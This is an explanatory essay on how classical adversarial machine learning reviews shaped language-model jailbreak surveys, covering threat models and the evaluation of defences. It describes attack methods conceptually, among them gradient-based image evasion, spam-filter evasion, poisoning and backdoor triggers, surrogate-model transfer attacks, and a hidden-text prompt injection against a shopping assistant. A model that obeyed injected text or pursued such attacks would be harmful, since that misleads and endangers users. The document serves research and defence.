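# Classical reviews of adversarial machine learning and what language model jailbreak surveys took from them

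## Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and three texts from 2016 to 2019

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. Researchers in the field first studied spam filters and other security software, turned to image recognition in the 2010s, and now work largely on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Between 2016 and 2019, three texts set out how researchers should describe attacks and test defences. Surveys of attacks on language models use much of the same vocabulary, which earlier researchers developed for classifiers, a simpler kind of system.

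### Classifiers and the attacks on them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. A spam filter has two classes, spam and legitimate mail, while an image classifier may have thousands. Classifiers learn from examples rather than following handwritten rules. During training, an algorithm goes through many examples, each labeled with the right answer, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's answers mostly match the labels. The parameters then stay fixed. For each new input, the model computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score.

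*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to force a machine learning system into a wrong output. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes a case from robotics. The vision system of the iCub, a humanoid robot, sorted pictures into 28 kinds of object, including cups and detergents. Researchers altered the pixels in a photograph of a laundry detergent until the system classified it as a cup. A person would still recognize the detergent in the altered picture, and the changes were hard to see until they grew fairly large.

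To find out which pixels to change, and in which direction, the attacker uses the gradient. This is a list of numbers, one for each pixel, that tells how fast a chosen score rises or falls when that pixel changes slightly. The attacker computes the gradient, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that helps "cup" against its rivals, and repeats. Written as an optimization problem, the attack is

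$$\max_{x'} \; \Big[ f_{\text{cup}}(x') - \max_{l \neq \text{cup}} f_l(x') \Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \le d_{\max}$$

where $x$ is the original photograph, $x'$ the altered one, $f_l$ the model's score for class $l$, and $d$ a measure of the distance between the two pictures. The limit $d_{\max}$ is the attack budget. Once the expression in brackets rises above zero, the classifier answers "cup".

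The same idea applies to spam, with words in place of pixels. A simple filter gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. Spammers misspell "bad" words, which are typical of spam, and add "good" words, which are common in legitimate mail. If they know the weights, they start with the most heavily weighted words, so they need only a few changes and the message stays readable. Like the detergent example, this is an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes only the input to a trained model.

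A poisoning attack changes the data from which the model learns. Biggio and Roli describe one in which the attacker sends spam full of good words. The filter trains on that spam, learns to treat the words as signs of spam, and starts to reject legitimate mail. Similarly, an attacker who tampers with an image classifier's training can plant a backdoor, so that the model classifies ordinary stop signs correctly but classifies a stop sign with the attacker's trigger on it as a speed-limit sign.

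### Safety training and jailbreaks

*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers train a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. They train it first on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet, and then on a smaller, curated set of data that turns it into a helpful and harmless chatbot. The later stage includes safety training, also called safety alignment. Developers need it because the first stage inevitably takes in harmful material, according to the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024). In some of this training, the model learns to imitate examples of safe answers. Some of it is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The trained model usually refuses harmful requests.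 Many companies also add a guardrail, a separate filter that checks the model's inputs or outputs.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content that its developers trained or configured it to refuse. It is a form of evasion attack, since it changes only the input and not the model. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that newer models are generally harder to attack than earlier ones, but find that most can still produce harmful text under attack. They allow that there may have been progress in the average case but see hardly any in the worst case.

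### The three texts

*Wild Patterns* is a history of the field that includes a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities under which a defence is meant to hold. Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, of the University of Cagliari and the company Pluribus One, circulated it in 2017 and published the journal version in *Pattern Recognition* in December 2018. They wrote for researchers in computer vision and computer security who had come to the field through deep learning and who, in their view, were rediscovering results from older work on spam and malware. Their declared aim was to connect the two bodies of work and correct misconceptions about how to evaluate security. They group their advice under three "golden rules": know your adversary, be proactive, and protect yourself. Both had taken part in the events they describe, and some of the older work for which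 they claim priority is their own.

Papernot, McDaniel and two colleagues, from Pennsylvania State University and the University of Michigan, first posted *SoK* on the preprint server arXiv in 2016 as "SoK: Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning". SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review paper that computer security conferences publish. The paper tried to organise research on attacks, which was scattered across machine learning, security, statistics and the theory of computation and had no common vocabulary. It sorts attacks and defences by threat model, which covers whether the attacker acts during training or afterwards, what the attacker knows, and what the attacker wants. Each part of the literature review ends with a short "take-away" for technical readers. *SoK* considers the whole system around a model, from the camera or network sensor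 to the action that follows, and treats evasion and poisoning as versions of one problem, in which the data a model receives in use differ from the data it learned from.

Most people would now look up the version that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues published at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy in April 2018, under the shorter title "SoK: Security and Privacy in Machine Learning". It omits two theorems from the 2016 version, along with the learning theory behind them. The 2016 version had built up to the first, a "no free lunch" theorem. Suppose an attacker is present with probability $q$, and the best model of a given type for the attacker's inputs has an expected loss (a measure of error) at least $\alpha_0$ higher than the best such model for ordinary inputs. Then no model of that type can bring its overall expected loss below the ordinary level plus $q\alpha_0$. The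 second theorem held that a richer type of model could recover some of this loss, given enough data. The 2018 version added, among other things, a section on trust models, which describe how far a system's designers can trust its data owners, providers, users and outsiders. A citation of the SoK for a proven tension between accuracy and robustness therefore has to refer to the 2016 version.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives advice on testing defences against adversarial examples and includes a checklist. Carlini and eight colleagues, at Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen, dated it 18 February 2019 and called it a living document. They put the source files on GitHub, invited changes and left the list of authors open. They wrote it because most published defences had been broken soon after publication, usually because their proposers had tested them badly. The advice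 is for researchers who build defences, and for readers and reviewers who have to decide whether to believe a defence paper. For every item on the checklist, Carlini and colleagues knew of several failed evaluations in which following it would have exposed the flaw. They warned that a useless defence could still satisfy the whole checklist, and that some of the strongest defences of the time did not.

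The three texts share contributors, so where they agree, their agreement is not fully independent. Nicolas Papernot co-wrote both the SoK and the guidelines. Ian Goodfellow, who also co-wrote the guidelines, commented on drafts of the SoK and on the timeline in *Wild Patterns*.

All three texts are also limited in scope. The threat model in *Wild Patterns* covers supervised learning (learning from labelled examples). The SoK concentrates on classification "for brevity", and most of the specific tests in the guidelines assume a classifier, often one for images. So in all three, a successful attack normally produces a wrong answer where a right one exists.

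### A wrong label and a harmful response

To score an attack on an image classifier, a program compares the model's output with the image's original label. The photograph of the detergent, for example, had a correct label before the attacker altered it. In the usual definition, given by Carlini and colleagues, an altered input $x'$ is an adversarial example if it lies within a small distance $\epsilon$ of a natural input $x$ and the model misclassifies it. Researchers assume that such a small change cannot alter what the picture shows, so the original label still holds and the program can count errors without a person checking the pictures.

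A language model's response comes with no such label. Rando and colleagues, who include Nicholas Carlini, first author of the 2019 guidelines, point out that "harmful" content has no formal definition. Someone or something therefore has to judge each response. Early studies used a crude rule, described in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026). They counted an attack as successful if the response did not open with one of a list of refusal phrases. But a model can skip the refusal and still write nothing useful. Later studies mostly use another language model to judge responses.

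How much does this matter in practice? The benchmark *JailbreakBench* (2024) offers one measure. Three experts labelled a set of prompts and responses and agreed with one another about 95% of the time, so people who know the subject can mostly settle the question. A rule-based judge matched the reference labels in only 56% of cases, where a coin toss would have managed 50%. Automatic judges have improved since, unevenly. Mu compared six of them with human labels on two sets of responses. On the harder set, 330 responses from which all outright refusals had been removed, the judging instructions from *JailbreakBench* reached 85.5% accuracy, which sounds respectable. Their precision was 64.7%: about a third of the responses they counted as jailbreaks were failures according to the human labels. (Mu ran the instructions on a different underlying model from the one the benchmark uses, so the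 figure is a test of the method more than of the original tool.)

Some of the disagreement is over what counts as success, and better judges would not remove it. JailbreakRadar, one of the six, accepts a relevant response that gives any of the requested information or shows willingness to give it, even in incomplete or fictional form. StrongReject, another of the six, scores a response by how specific and convincing it is. A vague, fictional answer could therefore pass JailbreakRadar's test but score poorly on StrongReject's. Human labels also depend on how success is defined. For Mu's other set of 400 responses, three annotators could choose "failed", "partially successful" or "successful", and Mu counted partial successes as successes. Counting them as failures would have lowered the share of successful attacks for the same responses.

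The contrast with the older field has exceptions. An attacker who disguises malware must end up with a program that still does its damage, and no fixed distance between files can guarantee that. Some researchers also argue that jailbreaks are the easier problem. An image classifier has to label pictures of guacamole "guacamole" and never give that label to pictures of cats, while a language model only has to avoid producing certain things, such as instructions for building explosives, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues answer that the same knowledge can come out in many forms, including as replies to a series of questions that each look innocent. Their answer seems right about scoring, because somebody still has to decide which outputs are forbidden.

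When a survey extends an older rule about errors, accuracy or robustness to cover jailbreaks, it has to specify who judged the responses and by what standard, which the rule did not need before.

### What to ask of a jailbreak survey

Put to a jailbreak survey, or to a defence evaluation that it reports, the older texts suggest these questions:

1. Where does the survey begin the history of such attacks, and whose work does it cite?
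2. Does it state what the attacker wants?
3. Does it state what the attacker knows about the model and about the defence?
4. Does it state what the attacker may change, and how much effort the attacker may spend?
5. Did anyone test the defence with attacks designed against that particular defence?
6. Who or what decided that an attack had succeeded, and do the success rates in the survey's tables measure the same thing?
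7. What does the defence cost ordinary users, for example in refusals of harmless requests?
8. Which of the older rules does the survey apply, which does it only cite, and which has it dropped?

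## Checking where a survey begins the history and whom it cites

Biggio and Roli begin the history of attacks on machine learning in 2004. Two later surveys, one on image classifiers and one on language models, begin it in 2013. The jailbreak survey by Yi and colleagues cites nothing older than 2020. A survey that starts late can leave out defences that had already failed, so its readers may try them again.

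### From spam filters to deep networks

The earliest work in the field that Biggio and Roli know of is a 2004 paper on spam filtering by Dalvi and colleagues. Lowd and Meek followed it with two more in 2005. All three papers showed how spammers could evade linear classifiers, the filters that add up word weights. Dalvi and colleagues also proposed a defence, which was to repeatedly simulate attacks and retrain the classifier on the results. Biggio and Roli see little difference between this and adversarial training, which researchers took up for deep networks about ten years later.

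In "Can Machine Learning Be Secure?" (2006), Barreno and colleagues questioned whether machine learning was suitable at all where somebody was trying to defeat it. They divided attacks into those made during training and those made afterwards, and suggested countermeasures. The threat model in *Wild Patterns* builds on their scheme.

The first poisoning attacks date from the same years. Newsome and colleagues (2006) misled a program that wrote signatures for recognising malware. Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) fed junk traffic to a system that was learning what normal network traffic looks like. Biggio and Roli also include the chatbot Tay in their history as a case of poisoning. Microsoft designed Tay to talk to young people on Twitter and imitate human behaviour, and shut it down after 16 hours because it had begun to post racist comments.

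By 2010 researchers knew that linear classifiers were easy to evade. Some tried to spread the weights more evenly, so that a spammer would have to change more words. Others expected nonlinear classifiers, whose decisions depend on combinations of features, to hold up better. That hope ended in 2013, when Biggio, Roli and six colleagues followed the gradient of several nonlinear classifiers, neural networks among them, and evaded them all. (The same method soon defeated a malware detector whose designers had reported that it was surprisingly robust.)

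Szegedy and colleagues reached a similar attack from another direction. They wanted to know what deep networks, which are neural networks with many layers, had learned about images. So they looked for the smallest change to a picture that would change the network's answer:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class that the network assigns to $x$, and the other symbols mean what they did in the detergent example. Szegedy and colleagues expected large changes, perhaps to the background or to the shape of an object, but the changes were almost invisible. Biggio and his colleagues had instead fixed the size of the change and pushed the classifier as far as they could towards a wrong answer. According to Biggio and Roli, this difference led many people to believe, mistakenly, that an adversarial example has to be the smallest change that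 works.

Biggio and his colleagues presented their paper at a conference in September 2013. Szegedy and colleagues posted a preprint in December 2013 and published it at a conference in 2014, which is why some authors date the discovery to 2013 and others to 2014.

### The complaint about 2014

Biggio and Roli call the belief that the field began in 2014 the "primary misconception" about it. They point to eleven papers that implicitly accept the date, eight in computer security and three in computer vision. Six of the eleven papers they criticize are by people who also worked on the other two classical texts. Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel, who co-wrote the SoK, both contributed to five of them. Nicholas Carlini, first author of the 2019 guidelines, wrote the sixth with David Wagner.

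Later authors, in this account, also rediscovered results that the older field already had. The main example is the surrogate model. An attacker who cannot see inside a classifier cannot compute its gradient. The 2013 paper by Biggio and his colleagues offered a way round this:

1. The attacker collects data similar to the data on which the target was trained, and may use the target's own answers as labels.
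2. The attacker trains a substitute classifier, the surrogate, on that data.
3. The attacker computes gradients on the surrogate and alters inputs until they fool it.
4. The attacker gives the altered inputs to the target, which often makes the same mistake.

This is a transfer attack, which an attacker prepares on one model, the surrogate, and uses on another. The 2013 experiment was limited because the surrogate used the same learning algorithm as the target and differed only in its training data. A few years later, Papernot and colleagues used surrogates against deep networks. Their attack worked even against defensive distillation, a defence that Papernot and McDaniel had helped to invent and that made gradients useless to an attacker. Biggio and Roli regard the surrogate attack as essentially their own idea, though they acknowledge that the later paper extended it to deep networks and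 refined the surrogate by sending carefully chosen queries to the target.

The dates support the complaint about surrogate models, but it is less convincing for the field as a whole. Invisible changes that fooled the best image classifiers were new, and they attracted far more researchers than spam filters had. Biggio and Roli themselves count more than 150 papers in two years. A survey can reasonably date widespread interest to 2014, but the ideas appeared earlier.

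Jailbreak research has since used surrogate models too. Yi and colleagues describe how Sitawarin and colleagues (2024) used a surrogate to attack language models whose internals the attacker cannot see. In the introduction to *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*, Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues (2023) explain the general method under the name "proxy model". Neither passage refers to the 2013 paper or to the later one by Papernot and colleagues.

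### Reactive and proactive arms races

Biggio and Roli draw a practical lesson from the history. They describe security as an arms race and distinguish two ways of running it.

In a reactive race, the attacker studies the defence and finds a way past it, then the designer studies the new attack and adds a countermeasure, and the cycle repeats. Image spam followed this pattern. In 2005 spammers began putting their messages inside attached pictures, where text filters could not detect them. Designers responded by matching pictures against known spam and extracting the text from suspicious images. Spammers then covered the pictures with random noise, which made them resemble the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs. Designers responded with classifiers trained on the pictures' visual features. Image spam has since declined, but spammers have kept inventing other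 tricks.

In a proactive race, the designer works out which threats matter, simulates the attacks, adds countermeasures where they seem necessary, and repeats the process before releasing the system. Biggio and Roli recommend this approach because a designer who only reacts cannot stop an attack that nobody has seen before. They acknowledge that reacting, for example by retraining often on newly collected attacks, can sometimes be more convenient and more effective, and that designers can simulate only the attacks that somebody has thought of.

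Shayegani and colleagues describe a race between attempts to extract private information from ChatGPT and fixes made in response. Li and colleagues (2023) found that direct requests for people's email addresses, which had worked on earlier models, no longer worked on ChatGPT. By March 2023, it also refused requests made in a jailbreak prompt. Shayegani and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had patched the weakness by hand. Li and colleagues then found a variation that worked.

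The survey by Shayegani and colleagues also covers the proactive approach, which it calls "red teaming": people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. For example, Perez and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write test questions for another, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and uncovered tens of thousands of offensive replies. This testing is the simulation step of the proactive race. The studies the survey cites for it in that passage all concern language and dialogue systems, and the oldest dates from 2019.

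### The surveys and their bibliographies

*Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, a survey by Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), is a useful comparison because Carlini and his co-authors wrote their guidelines mainly for image classification. The survey is written for people who build defences and devotes a section to the principles in the guidelines. It advises designers to define a threat model, simulate attackers who adapt to the defence, prove a minimum level of robustness where possible, run basic sanity tests and release their code.

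The section is concrete enough to use. As an example of a threat model, it gives a defence that claims to withstand an attacker who has full knowledge of the model, uses gradient-based or similar methods, and may move a picture by a Euclidean distance of less than 1.5. It also explains what the sanity tests can reveal:

- If an attack succeeds less often when it may change the picture more, the attack itself is probably faulty.
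- If an attacker with full knowledge does worse than one with none, the defence may be masking its gradients.
- If the same model resists attack with the defence removed, the defence may be contributing nothing.

Machado and colleagues also apply some of this. Their table of published defences has a column for later work that broke each one. The entry for defensive distillation, for instance, names Carlini and Wagner.

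The survey credits Szegedy and colleagues with first spotting the problem, and describes the contest between attacks and defences since then as having formed "a recent research area called *Adversarial Machine Learning*". Yet its bibliography includes a 2011 paper by Huang and colleagues with exactly that title and a 2010 paper by Barreno and colleagues, and it uses both to classify attacks. It also cites the 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues, and lists it in the table of defences as the source of an attack used in a test. *Wild Patterns* is missing, and so is the SoK, although eight entries have Papernot as first author. The advice on testing had reached the survey within 19 months of its publication, but the older history had not, even though several of the relevant papers were in the bibliography.

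Shayegani and colleagues do better on the history. They write that Biggio and Szegedy, each with colleagues, independently observed in 2013 that attackers can fool machine learning models, which agrees with the account of parallel discoveries in *Wild Patterns*. They also cover attacks on text classifiers from 2017 to 2019, including HotFlip, which used gradients to decide which characters to swap. They date the first jailbreaks to shortly after the launch of ChatGPT, when users shared prompts on blogs and social media, and they cite Twitter and Reddit posts for them. This starting point is sensible because nobody could jailbreak a model before developers had trained models to refuse.

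Their bibliography doesn't include *Wild Patterns*, the guidelines, or anything by Barreno, so it largely omits research from the spam filter years. It does include a 2004 paper on SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a website runs as a database command. Prompt injection, the other main attack in their survey, is named after SQL injection.

In Yi and colleagues' survey, 119 of the 126 bibliography entries date from 2023 or 2024. The bibliography includes none of the three classical texts and nothing by Barreno or Biggio. The oldest entry, the 2020 paper that introduced the language model GPT-3, is not about attacks. The oldest one on attacking language models is a 2022 study of red teaming. Some of the older field's researchers, including Carlini, McDaniel and Blaine Nelson, do appear, but as co-authors of new work on language models. Nelson co-wrote both the 2006 paper with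 Barreno and the 2013 paper with Biggio.

The late start affects what Yi and colleagues say about who came first. They call Zou and colleagues (2023) "a pioneer in this field" for a gradient-based jailbreak. They remark that such attacks resemble adversarial examples for text, but cite no source for the comparison. They then present ARCA, a method by Jones and colleagues, as though it followed from Zou's work, but Jones and colleagues posted it in March 2023, four months before Zou's paper appeared. According to Shayegani and colleagues, Jones and colleagues compared ARCA with two earlier methods, from 2020 and 2021. The 2021 method comes from a paper titled "Gradient-based adversarial attacks against text transformers". Zou and colleagues may well deserve narrower credit, for the first such attack to work on the major commercial chatbots.

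| Survey | Where its history of attacks starts | Cites *Wild Patterns*? | Cites the guidelines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machado and colleagues | 2013, with Szegedy and colleagues | No | Yes, for advice on testing defences |
| Shayegani and colleagues | 2013, with Biggio and Szegedy and their colleagues | No | No |
| Yi and colleagues | No account of earlier attacks on classifiers; oldest source on attacks from 2022 | No | No |

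A survey can also misjudge the older field by describing it too briefly. In the introduction to *Safeguarding Large Language Models*, a review of guardrails, Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024) contrast these filters with the methods of the "pre-LLM era", which they say concentrated on changing the model itself during training. Biggio and Roli's history includes many such methods, but it also includes filters that matched incoming pictures against known spam and classifiers that rejected any input too unlike their training data. Biggio and his colleagues tested a defence of the second kind on the iCub robot. It helped only against small changes and caused some extra errors on ordinary pictures. Designers of guardrails could use results like these.

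### What a citation can show

A reference is weak evidence that anyone used the cited work. Shayegani and colleagues explain projected gradient descent, a standard attack on image classifiers, and credit it to Gupta and colleagues (2018). That article, published in a medical imaging journal, uses a mathematical technique of the same name to reconstruct images from CT scans and is unrelated to attacks. For the fast gradient sign method, another standard attack, Shayegani and colleagues cite a 2019 paper that examined it rather than the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues that introduced it, which the survey cites elsewhere.

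A missing reference is also weak evidence. Yi and colleagues sort attacks into white-box and black-box without citing a source for the terms, which were in common use by 2024. *Wild Patterns* has 125 references but does not cite the SoK, which had been public since 2016 and covers much of the same ground. This omission does not show that Biggio and Roli knew nothing about threat models.

Ideas also reach surveys indirectly. Yi and colleagues cite Shayegani and colleagues, who cite the 2013 paper by Biggio and his colleagues. Some of the advice on testing has arrived in a similar way. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) reports a finding by Jain and colleagues (2023) that attackers have trouble adapting to certain simple defences for language models because searching for suitable text takes so much computation. Whether an attack can adapt to a defence is a central concern of the 2019 guidelines,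 but the passage credits only Jain and colleagues.

A bibliography is therefore most useful for finding passages worth reading. In an alphabetical list, the names to look for are Barreno, Biggio, Carlini and Papernot. The next step is to find where the survey cites each work, and whether it does so for a definition, a rule about testing or one attack among many. The SoK needs particular care because it has two titles and Papernot was first author of several other papers in 2016. The bibliography of Machado and colleagues alone lists three of them.

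## Stating what the attacker wants

All three classical texts make the attacker's goal part of the threat model. Their vocabulary can describe a jailbreak, but it fits awkwardly because it was meant for systems that classify or detect things and for attackers who profit from a wrong answer. Most jailbreak surveys state only that the attacker wants harmful or forbidden content, so whether a defence has failed depends on what someone later decides to call harmful.

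### Goals in the classical texts

Biggio and Roli describe a goal in three parts:

- The security violation is the kind of damage. An integrity violation gets something past the system without disturbing its normal operation. An availability violation stops legitimate users from using the system normally. A privacy violation reveals private information about the system, its users or its data.
- The attack specificity is the range of inputs the attacker cares about. A targeted attack concerns particular inputs, such as those of one user, and an indiscriminate attack concerns any input.
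- The error specificity is the range of wrong answers the attacker will accept. A specific error is one chosen class, and a generic error is any class except the right one.

The attack on the detergent photograph was an integrity violation. It targeted one picture and sought a specific error, which was to have the picture classified as "cup". A spammer who poisons a filter until it rejects legitimate mail commits an availability violation.

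The goal also determines what the attacker computes. To get the answer "cup", the attacker raised the score for "cup" above all its rivals. An attacker who would accept any wrong label would maximize a different quantity:

$$\max_{l \neq \text{detergent}} f_l(x') \; - \; f_{\text{detergent}}(x')$$

This rises above zero as soon as any other class overtakes the right one, so the attack is usually easier.

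The word "targeted" has more than one meaning in these papers. In a footnote to *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli warn that some authors use it for attacks that aim at a specific error. Carlini and colleagues report that usage in their guidelines, and Shayegani and colleagues follow it in their survey, where a targeted attack aims at a chosen class or string of text. A reader who applies the meaning from *Wild Patterns* to the guidelines or the survey will misread them.

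Papernot and colleagues start from the three classic concerns of computer security (confidentiality, integrity and availability) and add privacy. Attacks on confidentiality and privacy extract information about the model or its training data, such as patients' records. Attacks on integrity make the model produce outputs that the attacker chooses. Attacks on availability make outputs slow, unreliable or impossible to get. Papernot and colleagues regard availability as well defined only for the system around a model, not for the model alone. For instance, someone who tricks self-driving cars into stopping can block a highway.

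A machine learning system's attack surface is all the places where an attacker could interfere, and these can be found by following data through the system. Sensors or databases supply the input, software turns it into features, the model computes an output, and a person or machine acts on the output. In a car, the camera records an image, the software extracts the pixels, the model recognizes a stop sign, and the car brakes. An attacker may interfere before the data ever reach the computer. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial pictures and photographed the printouts, and a classifier still got them wrong. Attackers can also interfere during training, through poisoning attacks.

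Carlini and colleagues explain why a defence needs a stated goal. They treat the threat model as part of the defence because a scientific claim has to be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment must be able to contradict it. Without a threat model, they argue, claims about defences tend to be either impossible to falsify or trivially easy to falsify. Suppose a company announces that its filter makes a chatbot "safe". If the company can decide after each failure that the failure doesn't count, no experiment can contradict the claim. If every unwanted sentence counts, a single one is enough to disprove it.

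An attack outside a defence's stated threat model may teach researchers something useful, but Carlini and colleagues don't count it as breaking the defence. They also ask whether anyone would want to carry out the attack. They give the example of misread road signs, but add that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

### One jailbreak in three schemes

Shayegani and colleagues give an example of a jailbreak. Alice wants to know how to build a bomb. The developers have trained the model to refuse, but she manipulates her prompt until it answers.

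In the scheme of *Wild Patterns*, this is closest to an integrity violation, since Alice gets past the safety training and the model still works normally for everybody else. The other two parts of the goal, attack specificity and error specificity, are harder to apply. Attack specificity separates attacks on one user or service from attacks on all of them, but Alice is the user. Error specificity assumes a list of classes, only one of which is correct. Alice doesn't want one particular output, since countless different texts could explain how to build a bomb. But she also wouldn't accept every output that isn't a refusal, because a poem about bombs is no use to her.

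The SoK's definition of integrity fits better, because it covers any output the attacker chooses. Getting a model to give bomb-making instructions it would otherwise withhold doesn't necessarily breach confidentiality, by which Papernot and colleagues mean the secrecy of the model and its training data, because the instructions may already be public. Jailbreaking is a method, and it can serve several goals. An attacker who uses a jailbreak to extract a stranger's email address from the training data, as Li and colleagues did with ChatGPT, is attacking privacy.

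A larger gap appears when Alice's request is traced through the SoK's data pipeline. Her prompt goes in and the answer comes back to her. In Papernot and colleagues' examples, the system then acts, by stopping a car or blocking network traffic, but here Alice acts, and the people she harms may never have used the system. Papernot and colleagues explicitly excluded the effects of AI on safety in society, and referred readers to a review by Amodei and colleagues. Much of the harm that people fear from jailbreaks therefore falls outside the SoK's scheme.

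The guidelines are about erroneous outputs, but Alice wants accurate instructions that the developers' rules forbid the model from giving. Shayegani and colleagues make a similar distinction between attacks that cause errors in classifiers and jailbreaks that elicit unsafe outputs. The closest parallel in the guidelines is malware detection, where the defender may care only about the mistake of classifying a malicious program as harmless.

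The old schemes work well again when the attacker and the user are different people. In another example from Shayegani and colleagues, Bob uses a shopping assistant in his browser, and Charlie, a dishonest seller, hides text on a product page so that the assistant will recommend his product. This attack, called prompt injection, violates integrity, targets the assistant's users, and seeks one specific output. It also follows the SoK's pipeline from the collection of data to an action. Jailbreaks move closer to this pattern when the model is an agent, which can act for itself using tools such as email or a web browser. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), a successful jailbreak gives the attacker all of the agent's tools for the rest of the session.

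### Goals in the jailbreak surveys

Biggio and Roli put the attacker's goal first in their threat model, but jailbreak surveys mostly sort attacks by something else. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by the weakness in training that they exploit, such as a conflict between being helpful and being harmless. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by technique. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by the attacker's access to the model.

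| Survey | What the attacker wants | Main way of sorting attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Shayegani and colleagues | To control the output, break alignment or degrade performance | Kind of system attacked |
| Dong and colleagues | Mostly "harmful content" | Access to the model |
| Yi and colleagues | Malicious responses, against usage policy and society | Access to the model |
| Peláez-González and colleagues | Unsafe outputs that compromise the model's integrity | Weakness in training |
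| Wang and colleagues | A response that a judge finds to meet a harmful objective | Technique |
| Wu and colleagues | Outputs that violate ethical safeguards | Access to the model |
| *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* | Outputs below safety or ethical standards | Technique |

None of the seven surveys classifies attacks mainly by goal, though Yi and colleagues mention two others that do. Rao and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's intent, and Geiping and colleagues by the model's harmful behaviour. The trend is towards classifying attacks by how they work. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses a "mechanism-first" taxonomy of seventeen ways to get past a model's safety controls. This helps an engineer who wants to know which attacks a filter misses, but is less useful for understanding what the filter is supposed to prevent.

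Shayegani and colleagues come closest to the older practice. They adopt the rule that a threat model includes the attacker's goal, and they combine that goal with the attacker's access, the type of attack and where the malicious input enters. Their three goals map roughly onto the SoK's. An attacker who only wants worse answers is attacking availability, which for Papernot and colleagues includes output quality. An attacker who wants the model to write insecure code that harms its user is attacking integrity.

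Other authors kept the word "integrity" but less of its meaning. The 2026 survey of agents codes the goal of jailbreaking simply as integrity, which agrees with the classical usage. Wu and colleagues write that jailbreaks degrade a model's integrity by corrupting its internal features and, over time, embedding harmful behaviour that persists. But a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so it could have such a lasting effect only if somebody later trained the model on the conversation or if the system stored it. The columns under "Threat Model" in their main table (input, model, system, human and social) list places to attack and leave out the attacker's goal.

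Many definitions appeal to a policy. Yi and colleagues refer to responses "against the usage policy and society", but these are two different standards, since a company's rules may forbid harmless things or permit harmful ones. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) defines jailbreaking as inducing a model to violate safety policies. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) adds that the attacker wants to spend little effort and to find prompts that work across many tasks and models. It also excludes some attackers, including those who can retrain the model. This is a proper threat model in the sense of the guidelines, although an attack's success still depends on whether the output counts as "harmful content".

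Dong and colleagues list 41 attacks in a table with a "targeted property" column, which they say covers toxicity, privacy, fairness and hallucination (a model's confident false statements). Twenty-six of the entries are just "harmful content", and five more combine it with something else, such as leaked private data. One entry, "jailbreak attack evaluation", is the purpose of a testing tool, not something an attacker could want.

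The abstract of *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* separates jailbreaks from hallucinations by intent, which is sensible, since a model can make things up without being attacked. But the survey's background section describes the jailbreak problem as the generation of "incorrect or inappropriate outputs" and calls jailbreaking a "structural hallucination". This description leaves out the attacker's goal, so it would count a chatbot getting a date wrong as a jailbreak.

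Reviews state attackers' motives less often than their goals. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, does list extortion, brand damage and political protest as motives for attacks on availability.

Wang and colleagues have the most exact definition. They write the attacker's goal as

$$\sup_{P} \; \Pr_{R \sim \text{LLM}(P)} \big[\, \text{JUDGE}(R, G) = \text{True} \,\big]$$

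Here $P$ is the prompt, $R$ is a response that the model may give, and $G$ is a harmful objective fixed in advance, such as obtaining instructions for a bomb. The attacker looks for the prompt most likely to produce a response that the judge accepts. If a guardrail checks the prompt or the response, the attack also has to get past it.

Defining success by the judge's verdict solves the problem that Alice has no single output in mind, because any response that satisfies the judge will do. But the formula then tests for the judge's approval instead of whether Alice gets what she wants. It may count a plausible bomb recipe as a success even if the recipe doesn't work.

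### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list seven difficulties, beginning with vague goals, across six areas of research. They find six of the seven in work on jailbreaks.

Rando and colleagues argue that failure is harder to define for a language model than for a classifier, because a classifier has one task and a language model has many. Developers want the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, attackers want something harmful, and both aims are matters of judgement. Even the broad rule that any input leading to harmful content is an attack has absurd results. It would count a user who types in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, though the user already had the text. Rando and colleagues add that jailbreaks have no natural limit on the input, because a dangerous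 answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt.

The vagueness of the attacker's goal makes the problem harder to solve. Attacks on image classifiers use a gradient to increase a number. There is no formula for harm, so researchers use a substitute, such as the probability that the response opens with "Sure, I can help you with that". Even the substitute is hard to optimize, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but can only replace a piece of text with another. When Rando and colleagues wrote, people working by hand still found stronger attacks than automatic methods did.

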